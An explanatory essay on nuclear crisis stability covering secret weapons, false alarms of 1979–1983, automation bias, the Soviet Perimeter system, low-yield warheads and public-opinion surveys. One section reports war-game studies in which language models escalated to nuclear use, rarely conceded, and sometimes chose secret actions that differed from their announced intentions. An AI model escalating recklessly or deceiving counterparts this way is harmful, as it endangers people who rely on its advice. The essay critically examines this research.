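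Green and Long's main case in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) is the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. They explain that American leaders kept their success secret in the 1960s for fear that the Soviets would build quieter submarines. The secret leaked anyway, so the United States spent years protecting something the Soviets already knew. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began spying for the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and was not arrested until 1985. The navy's top officer told reporters that the spy ring could have done the most damage in anti-submarine warfare (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

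Over the same period, American officials became more open about their intentions. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from official statements that Soviet missile submarines were targets. Such statements could encourage the Soviet navy to stay near home and guard its submarines instead of threatening Western shipping. But they could also add to the pressure on Soviet leaders in a crisis to launch the submarines' missiles before losing them.

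Green and Long's most alarming example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme from the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The evidence comes from East German intelligence. The United States had good reason to hide the programme, because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. They may have done so in the mid-1980s. A leader who couldn't test such a weapon might start a war relying on an advantage that no longer existed.

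Governments can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were effective, but apparently fed them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them.

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that in a crisis, governments may reveal weapons they had kept secret as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Russia may have had similar aims in November 2024, when it fired the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable missile carrying no nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

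Secrecy can also mislead the government that owns the weapon. Green and Long report that many participants in classified American war games don't have access to the most secret programmes. They have to trust that these programmes, which one participant called "magic pixie dust", will work. Holmes (2020) adds in *Article Review 145* that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions.

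Hidden nuclear weapons were probably most dangerous during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing that the Soviet Union had about 100 short-range nuclear warheads there. They also thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were more than 40,000. If Kennedy had known about the warheads, they might have helped deter him from invading. Because they were secret, he could have ordered an invasion without realising how likely it was to become nuclear.

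### Misjudgements before past wars

Governments have often misjudged how a war would go. In 1904 Russian leaders expected to beat Japan easily, while Japan's planners thought their chances were about even, but Japan won. Before the 1991 Gulf War, some American forecasters predicted thousands of American deaths, but about 150 Americans died in combat. In 2022 Russia expected to take Kyiv within days but failed to capture it.

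It is hard to tell how much new technology contributed to these mistakes. Stealth aircraft and precision-guided bombs helped make the Gulf War one-sided, and few people had seen them used on that scale. But Saddam Hussein also doubted American resolve, and had told the American ambassador that her country could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. Russia's errors in 2022 came more from misjudging Ukrainian morale, Western aid and the state of its own army than from any secret weapon.

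A bad outcome also doesn't prove that a leader misjudged the odds, since a state with a 30% chance of winning will usually lose. As with pre-emptive wars, the count leaves out cases that ended peacefully. The historical record supports the claim that governments misjudge military strength, but it can't show that rapid technological change makes them do so more often.

Better intelligence has sometimes corrected large errors. In the late 1950s American analysts projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962, and Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union probably had about four. This discovery calmed fears in Washington, but American officials then publicly exposed Khrushchev's bluff, which made the Soviet Union look weak. That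 was probably one reason he sent missiles to Cuba the next year.

The number of weapons a country has is weak evidence of how it plans to use them. The US Navy spent decades preparing for Soviet attacks on Atlantic shipping. According to CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, the Soviet navy never planned such attacks, and didn't buy ships or train for them. In 2022 the United States had excellent intelligence on Russia's plans to invade Ukraine, yet many US officials expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

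### Why inspections can make a state less safe

A government could remove some of this uncertainty by letting its rival inspect its forces. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is that inspectors could learn too much. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating on an arms control agreement, but not so much that the rival would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces.

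In their model, one state promises not to develop a weapon and another watches for cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the promise holds if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the cheater loses if the deal collapses, *G* is its gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. With *S* = 2, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.2, deterring a programme with a 10% chance of success requires a 33% chance of detection. If faster technology raises the chance of success to 20%, and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to about 88%, so monitoring would have to be much more intrusive.

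Coe and Vaynman find that without the security problem, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. If inspectors could detect every violation immediately and learned nothing else of military value, the other side could respond as quickly as it would without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had little left to hide, but it still obstructed inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The resulting doubts about its weapons contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which their spies could count without inspectors.

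The same problem is extreme for a state that protects its nuclear missiles by hiding them, because inspectors who confirm how many it has may also learn where they are. AI might be even harder to limit. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the military and civilian uses of AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets.

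The problem can ease, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union both came to see the security risks as mild and agreed to inspections in the 1987 treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by social unrest or a change of leader can sometimes make an agreement possible.

### Would it be safer to reach AGI sooner?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments can't tell how far their rivals have progressed. In her essay for the same volume, she compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty led to repeated crises. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Faster progress would shorten the dangerous period if governments could track it through signs such as published test results and the computing power used. She also hopes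 AGI could help governments predict how rivals would interpret their actions.

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, considers unrestrained speed the danger. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He says competition already makes companies cut corners. Outside testers used to have months with some new models but now often get days or weeks, and three leading companies' safety policies say they may relax their safeguards if others do. He expects rivalry between governments to encourage worst-case assumptions, with too little time for the talks and shared ideas that eventually steadied the Cold War.

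Part of this disagreement is about timing. If AGI is 20 years away, going faster could remove a decade of uncertainty, but if it is two years away, going faster might save only months. Going faster also helps only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. With a 1% yearly chance of war, the risk over 20 years is about 18%. Shortening the period to 10 years cuts this to about 10%. But if the race also triples the yearly risk, the total rises to about 26%.

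Emery-Xu and colleagues' model offers some support for openness, though not for speed. In the model, two states race to build a dangerous technology, and each can improve its chance of winning by spending less on safety. Both may ease off if they learn that one is far ahead, but they may abandon safety if they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of each side's abilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly "decisive", meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. Many people expect AGI to be decisive in this way. The model also treats disaster as an accident with the technology rather than a war.

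Clear information could even cause a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems contribute more than private information to the risk of an attack before one state develops superintelligence. If so, a government might strike because it learned exactly how close a rival was to superintelligence, and faster progress would make power shift more quickly.

Kreps therefore makes a better case for openness than for speed, and governments could share more information without going faster. She acknowledges that a state may lose out if it opens up while its rival stays secret. Brundage's evidence of corner-cutting is stronger, but it bears more directly on accidents than on war. He thinks governments can roughly estimate each other's computing power, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Such estimates wouldn't show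 who was using the chips, what for, or how good their algorithms were.

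## Less time to decide, false alarms and automation

A government warned of incoming missiles has minutes to work out whether the attack is real and how to respond. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, puts the traditional window for checking a warning and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

### From sensor to launch order

A missile takes about half an hour to fly from one continent to another. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of its engines within about a minute. Officers then compare the satellite data with other sources, and commanders brief the national leader. If the leader orders a response, staff have to send the order and crews have to carry it out. Governments don't publish exact timings, but rough figures for an American response might look like this:

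| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 |
| Officers check the warning | 3 |
| Commanders reach and brief the president | 3 |
| Staff send the order and crews fire | 5 |
| Total, leaving out the decision itself | 12 |

If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the president would have 18 minutes to decide, but only 3 if it comes from a submarine 15 minutes away. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive before American crews could fire.

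According to AI Frontiers, hypersonic gliders, which fly low and manoeuvre around sensors, cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. This is most plausible for a country that relies on ground radar, which can't detect a low-flying glider until it is fairly close. Infrared satellites would still detect the rocket that launches the glider, but their operators would find it harder to tell where the glider was going.

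Faster analysis can give a leader more or less time to decide, depending on which side has the analysis. If software cut the checking and briefing in the table from six minutes to two, the president would gain four minutes. But if the enemy can find and hit a missile launcher within minutes, the launcher's owner has less time to decide whether to fire it, which adds to "use it or lose it" pressure.

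Leaders can save the most time by authorising officers in advance to fire under certain conditions, because nobody then has to brief the leader or wait for a decision. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the late 1950s, in case an attack cut them off from him. But delegating the decision also excludes the person most likely to know of a political reason to wait.

### Launch on warning

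Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead explodes. It appeals to governments that worry about losing their silo-based missiles. The United States keeps this option for its roughly 400 land-based missiles, and Russia is widely believed to have it too. The Pentagon says China is working towards it.

Nobody can call a nuclear missile back after launch, so a government that fired on a false warning would start a nuclear war by mistake. A government could instead wait for the first explosions and retaliate with whatever weapons survived. Waiting is much easier for a country with missile submarines at sea, because it could still retaliate after losing its silos. A technology that could locate those submarines would therefore make launch on warning more tempting, even if missiles flew no faster.

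Preparations for launch on warning may also look like preparations for a first strike, as Horowitz and colleagues point out.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack but also produces one false alarm a year, and real attacks happen once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so a lone alarm has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real.

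If an independent check, such as a radar station, confirmed every real attack and 1% of false alarms, only 10 of the 1,000 false alarms would pass it, along with the one real alarm. A confirmed alarm would then be real about 1 time in 11.

| Evidence | False alarms that get this far in 1,000 years | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One check agrees | 10 | 9% |
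| Two checks agree | 0.1 | 91% |

A government with no time for checks has to decide based on the alarm alone (the first row). If it launched on every alarm, it would start a war by mistake within about a year. Waiting for one check would reduce mistaken launches to about once a century, and waiting for two would reduce them to once in 10,000 years.

The checks help this much only if they fail for different reasons. If both radar stations use the same faulty software, the second might wrongly confirm 30% of the false alarms that passed the first. Three false alarms would then pass both checks in a thousand years, and only a quarter of the alarms that passed both would be real.

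In a crisis, leaders may also believe a single alarm more readily. In the example, the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is about 1 in 365,000. If a leader thinks the daily chance has risen to 1 in 100 during a crisis, a single alarm seems almost 80% likely to be real. But if the true chance is only 1 in 10,000, the alarm is less than 4% likely to be real.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

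On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that the attack wasn't real. By then, fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president wasn't on board.

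In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip made similar screens show changing numbers of Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers again found that the sensors had detected no missiles. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly received a call at three in the morning about 2,200 incoming missiles. He was about to wake the president when he learned it was a false alarm. Accounts differ on whether the call came in 1979 or 1980.

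The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. A new satellite system reported five American missiles with the highest level of confidence, probably because of sunlight reflecting off clouds. Ground radars could not have detected real missiles until several minutes later. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with only five missiles and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

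In both American cases, a quick and fairly independent check was available. Petrov had to rely largely on his own judgement.

### Would a shorter Cuban crisis have gone worse?

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Recordings of that day's meetings show that he expected to bomb the missile sites. He and his advisers debated in secret for most of a week, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade instead. AI Frontiers points out that many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first few days, before Kennedy's team rejected them.

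If Kennedy had been forced to decide on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, he would probably have ordered an air strike. An invasion might have followed, and Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear warheads that he didn't know about. This makes the claim that a one-day crisis might have ended worse quite convincing.

However, some of the worst moments came near the end of the crisis. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. A shorter crisis would have left less time for accidents like these. Extra time probably helps most before opposing forces are on alert and close to each other.

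Missiles in 1962 could already cross an ocean in about half an hour. Kennedy still had a week to debate because some of the Cuban sites were unfinished and he could keep their discovery secret. Commercial satellites would make that kind of secret much harder to keep today.

### What near misses prove

All of these episodes ended without nuclear use. Some people conclude that the world was lucky, and others that the safeguards worked. Which view is right depends on how many more things would have had to go wrong before a launch. In 1979 officers found the mistake before the alert reached the stage of involving the president. If Petrov had reported the 1983 alarm as a real attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, overlook the lack of radar confirmation, and order a launch.

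Suppose four more safeguards would have had to fail before a launch. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 10,000. But if fear of war made everyone more willing to believe the alarm, and each safeguard had a 50% chance of failing, the chance would be 1 in 16. No known alarm has got past enough safeguards to show which figure is more accurate.

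Near misses prove that warning systems fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a failure would lead to war. Known cases may also be unrepresentative, since governments keep some secret and writers prefer the dramatic ones. Officials also learn from near misses. After a false alarm in 1979, for example, the United States built a separate facility for testing its warning software.

### Automation bias

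A person supervising an automated system may not be much of a safeguard because of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments in which people using a good but imperfect automated system missed problems that it didn't flag, and followed its advice even when their training suggested that the plane was in danger.

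During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Both times, people made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found that Patriot crews commonly trusted the system uncritically.

In the example of the yearly false alarm, automation bias would make an officer's check almost useless. If the officer accepts 90% of false alarms instead of 1%, only about 1 in 900 confirmed alarms is real.

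Better displays might help. Petrov's screen showed the words "launch" and "missile strike", but the satellite had only detected a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that showing operators what the sensor measured would encourage them to think for themselves, although they would need time to interpret the data.

People can also trust machines too little. They tend to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. Officers who had dealt with several false alarms might therefore dismiss a real one.

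### The case that better analysis would help

Automation may also prevent false alarms from becoming dangerous. Simple software that compared command-post screens with the original sensor data could have exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 almost at once. If software could do an independent check in 30 seconds, even a leader with five minutes left would have time for it. An alarm that passed the check would have a 1 in 11 chance of being real, instead of 1 in 1,000.

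Horowitz and colleagues also expect automation to help officers handle growing amounts of data and to keep communications working under attack. A leader who is confident that an order to retaliate will get through has less reason to send it early. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and reasoning errors that distort human decisions.

Petrov's false alarm shows the limits of this argument, because the automated analysis was wrong. An AI system examining the same satellite data might have been better at recognising reflected sunlight, but it wouldn't have been an independent check. Nobody has data from a real nuclear first strike to train such a system on. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning could at best report that something unusual was happening.

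Software that tries to judge an enemy's intentions is even riskier. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence used a computer program called VRYAN to warn leaders if they needed to strike first to prevent the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears, so the program's results made those fears worse.

### Perimeter and the temptation to automate

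The best-known example of automation in nuclear command is Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand". According to former Soviet officers, leaders would have switched it on during a crisis. Sensors would then have monitored Soviet territory for the light, radiation, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected an explosion and the system couldn't contact the military's General Staff, it would have waited between 15 minutes and an hour, then given launch authority to officers in a bunker. These officers could send up rockets to transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

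In this account, people still made the final decision, but a machine determined who would make it. Sources disagree about how automatic the system was, and some former officials say the Soviet Union never put it into service.

Perimeter may have reduced the danger of a false alarm. Horowitz and colleagues report that its purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders, who could wait for proof of an attack if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. This would explain why they kept it secret from the Americans. But the system could have been dangerous if it had registered an accidental explosion as an attack while its links to the General Staff were down.

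Horowitz and colleagues argue that countries with the least secure nuclear forces have the most reason to automate. A country that is sure it can retaliate gains little from responding faster and has no reason to accept new risks of accidents. A weaker country may think automation is its only chance of retaliating. A ruler who fears a coup might also prefer machines because using them would mean trusting fewer people with the weapons.

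North Korea fits this argument fairly well. A law it passed in 2022 calls for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, although this may mean officers following orders given in advance rather than a machine launching the strike. China is a less clear example. Horowitz and colleagues say its officials have worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms, and have invested in AI partly for this reason.

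AI Frontiers disagrees that governments will hand the launch decision to machines. It argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to share power, and a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. But public requests may not reveal a secret programme. A leader might also refuse to let a machine decide in peacetime but switch on a system like Perimeter if they expected to be killed.

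### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could affect nuclear decisions without controlling any weapons. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London says that nobody is giving chatbots control of missiles, but that armed forces already use them to advise human strategists.

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five AI models, each time using copies of a single model to run eight imaginary countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

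In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached strategic nuclear war |
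|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so 7% is a single case. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think, so the result is better evidence about desperate last moves than about hurried decisions.

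The study's best-known number, 95%, has caused confusion. In Payne's paper, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. AI Frontiers describes it as how often the models "reached for the nuclear trigger". *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, which could also be correct because a game counts if either side used such a weapon.

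Payne's simulation also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. These replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars, while Gemini chose its one strategic war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from this result to criticise how Payne designed and interpreted the feature. The two-to-one ratio of accidental to chosen wars depends on how often he made accidents happen and how severe he made them, so it isn't evidence of how common accidents would be in a real crisis.

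Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test with many more trials. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap might reflect real differences in strategy as well as bias.

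The gap between the two studies is partly due to repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would give about a 28% chance over a game. The rest probably comes from the format, since Payne's models could win or lose, faced an opponent who could also escalate, and in some cases played a leader described as unpredictable.

In simulations like these, a model's advice can change with the wording, the country or the run, which is a good reason not to rely on one answer. The simulations can't show what a president would do after reading that advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and the models may just be reproducing what strategists and novelists wrote in their training data. A more useful experiment would give some teams of experienced officials an AI adviser and others none, then compare their decisions.

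Simulated war games have already influenced policy advice. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, Keay and Peters (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a war over Taiwan, with 100 runs of each scenario. The United States won 21% of the time in the basic scenario and 35% with more short-range and medium-range nuclear weapons in the region. When the United States used nuclear weapons early, 13.7% of the runs ended in a general nuclear exchange. Keay and Peters recommend that the United States acquire more short-range and medium-range nuclear weapons and consider using them first in a war over Taiwan. But they had given the model their own theory of escalation and data from their own exercise, so its results are not independent evidence for that theory.

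### Pledges to keep humans in control

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will remain in control of the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association collects their statements in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| Country | Main commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | Promised in 2022, and again in May 2026, to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
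| Russia | Said in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leaders |
| China | Agreed with the United States in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| United Kingdom | Promised in 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joined Britain and the United States in 2022 in promising human control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions, and referred to this again in 2026 |
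| India | Said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

These promises are easy to make, because few leaders want to give up the decision anyway. The American, British and French wording covers both the decision and the information that reaches a leader, whereas India's statement mentions only decisions. None of the seven countries has ruled out using AI in early warning or to prepare options for a leader.

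In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association calls the principle of human control necessary but "woefully insufficient". It says that governments have no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce human control. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have met the usual definition of humans in the loop, and so would a president with three minutes to approve a launch that software recommended.

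## Weapons that cost their user less

A government may use a weapon of mass destruction because it expects to gain more than it loses, even if it doesn't fear its opponent. The possible losses include retaliation, harm to its own people, blame from other countries, and its leaders' revulsion. New technology can reduce all of these.

In a simple model, a leader uses the weapon if the gain is larger than

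*a* × *r* × *L* + *S* + *M*

Here *a* is the chance that others identify the attacker, *r* is the chance that they then respond, and *L* is the harm that response does to the attacker. *S* is the harm the weapon does to its user, and *M* is the weight of the leader's moral objections. Suppose the gain is 12, *r* is 80%, *L* is 50 and *M* is 5.

| | Chance of identification | Self-harm | Total expected cost |
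|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 5 | 46 |
| Weapon is easier to control | 90% | 1 | 42 |
| Attack is easier to deny | 10% | 5 | 14 |
| Both | 10% | 1 | 10 |

The attack becomes worthwhile only with both changes. A technology that removes one restraint may therefore seem harmless until a second technology removes another.

Weapons with fewer drawbacks for the user matter more when a leader is choosing what to use during a war than when the war begins. Fewer drawbacks alone don't explain why a war starts.

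### Smaller nuclear weapons

In 2018 the Trump administration decided to put a small warhead, the W76-2, on some US submarine-launched missiles. Its yield is thought to be about 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. The US Navy had deployed it by early 2020.

Officials worried that Russia, if it were losing a conventional war, might use one small nuclear weapon and bet that the United States would not dare to retaliate with a large one. They argued that a small American warhead would make nuclear war less likely, because the threat of retaliation would be more believable and Russia would be less likely to take the risk.

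Critics reply that a weapon easier to use in retaliation is also easier to use first. James Cartwright, a retired general who had been the second-highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, said in 2015 that a president might see the B61-12 bomb as more usable because of its lower yield and fallout. Critics also object that Russian radar operators who detect a single missile from an American submarine can't tell whether it carries one small warhead or several large ones.

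Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different governments' decisions. Nobody has good evidence for the actual probabilities, but suppose that in a war between the two countries, Russia has a 10% chance of using nuclear weapons first and the United States has a 1% chance. If the small warhead cuts the Russian chance to 6% and raises the American one to 3%, the total falls from 11% to 9%. If it instead raises the American chance to 8%, the total rises to 14%.

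History suggests that small size alone does not make a nuclear weapon likely to be used. In the 1960s the United States had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in Europe, including the Davy Crockett, whose warhead exploded with the force of only about 20 tons of TNT. The United States used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although North Vietnam had none of its own. Russia has more than a thousand short-range warheads and has not used one in Ukraine, despite serious defeats in 2022. But older small weapons were much less accurate, so they are an imperfect guide to how leaders would treat precise ones.

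### A taboo or a calculation?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral norm helps explain this restraint. She compares American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, where deterrence is a weaker explanation. She finds that officials increasingly saw nuclear weapons as unacceptable, or at least expected others to condemn their use. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that a norm can constrain leaders who don't share it.

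Others think the restraint was mostly strategic. In 1966, scientists advising the Pentagon studied using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They concluded that the weapons would have few good targets and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained some too. The political scientist T. V. Paul takes a middle position, in which leaders follow a "tradition" of non-use because they care about their reputation and don't want to set a precedent.

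These explanations lead to different predictions about new technology. If leaders obey a taboo, they should reject a small, clean nuclear weapon as firmly as a large one. If they instead weigh the consequences, they should become more willing to use nuclear weapons as the weapons become more effective and less destructive to civilians.

### What the survey experiments found

Survey experiments have tested these predictions on the public. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about an attack on a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria. Only about a fifth preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Those who opposed using nuclear weapons seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow, which is closer to Paul's tradition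 than to a taboo.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave Americans recruited by the polling company YouGov a harder choice. In their scenario, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can invade, which would probably kill another 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* gives the results for the two strikes that would kill 100,000 people.

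| Strike on the city | Share who preferred it to an invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million | Slightly under half |

The death tolls in the first two rows were the same, so the gap of about 11 percentage points between them roughly measures how much respondents objected to nuclear weapons as such. But most of those who would bomb a city would do it with either weapon.

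More people approved of the strikes than preferred them, so some would apparently back a president who ordered a strike they would not choose themselves. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, at least 59% said they would support a president who ordered any of the three strikes. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the most shocking result was that 60% would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians.

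Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, reused the Iranian scenario with 2,957 American adults in 2024 and varied the number of American troops who would die if the ground war continued. When they gave no number, about one in seven respondents preferred a nuclear strike. With 40,000 American deaths expected, 50% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 35.9% preferred one that would kill 2 million. Both figures are lower than in the 2017 study, even though twice as many Americans were at risk. The difference might reflect changing attitudes, but the samples also differed, as Slovic and colleagues used a paid online panel with roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

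They also found that the number of Iranian deaths made little difference to support for a nuclear strike when people saw only one nuclear option. Averaged over all versions of the scenario, 27.6% preferred the strike when it would kill 2 million and 31.6% when it would kill 100,000.

Slovic and colleagues then offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Among people who had first seen only the deadlier strike, total support for a nuclear attack rose from 27.6% to 40%. Among those who had first seen only the less deadly one, it rose only from 31.6% to 32.2%. Both groups now faced the same three options, so the gap of nearly eight points probably came from what they had seen earlier. One respondent called the less deadly strike "kind of like a bargain".

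The lower death toll in this experiment came from choosing a different target rather than a smaller bomb. But a low-yield weapon might also seem more acceptable if it were listed alongside much deadlier options.

Slovic and colleagues treated agreement with each of eight statements, such as one supporting the death penalty, as a sign of a punitive outlook. Respondents who agreed with at least five were almost five times as likely to prefer a nuclear strike as those who agreed with at most one. Women were more likely than men to support a strike whenever the scenario gave a number of American deaths.

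People in several other countries share these attitudes. In experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, Dill, Sagan and Valentino also found, in *Kettles of Hawks*, that support for using nuclear weapons depends on whether they work better than conventional ones, and that it falls as more civilians would die. Experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, found that 37% to 54% supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out. None of the imagined targets in those experiments had nuclear weapons.

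### From the public to presidents

Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* reports Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that public opinion is unlikely to seriously restrain a president in wartime. Their results support this fairly well, but they concern what voters would accept and don't show that a president, who has to order the strike, would want to use nuclear weapons.

The surveys also leave out much of the politics. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. In a real crisis, generals, allies and members of Congress would probably argue in public, and voters might follow them. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the fictional military chiefs in Sagan's experiments gave no advice, although experts would probably speak out against such a strike. Fear, however, could increase support. Horschig (2021) suggests,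 drawing on a psychological theory, that people become more willing to support a nuclear strike when reminded of their own death.

*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, argues more broadly that theoretical flaws in this research make it harder to understand why states don't use nuclear weapons. One reason for caution is that a norm can exist between governments even if some of their citizens don't share it. A leader with no moral objection to nuclear weapons might still refuse to use them because other governments would treat the country as an outlaw.

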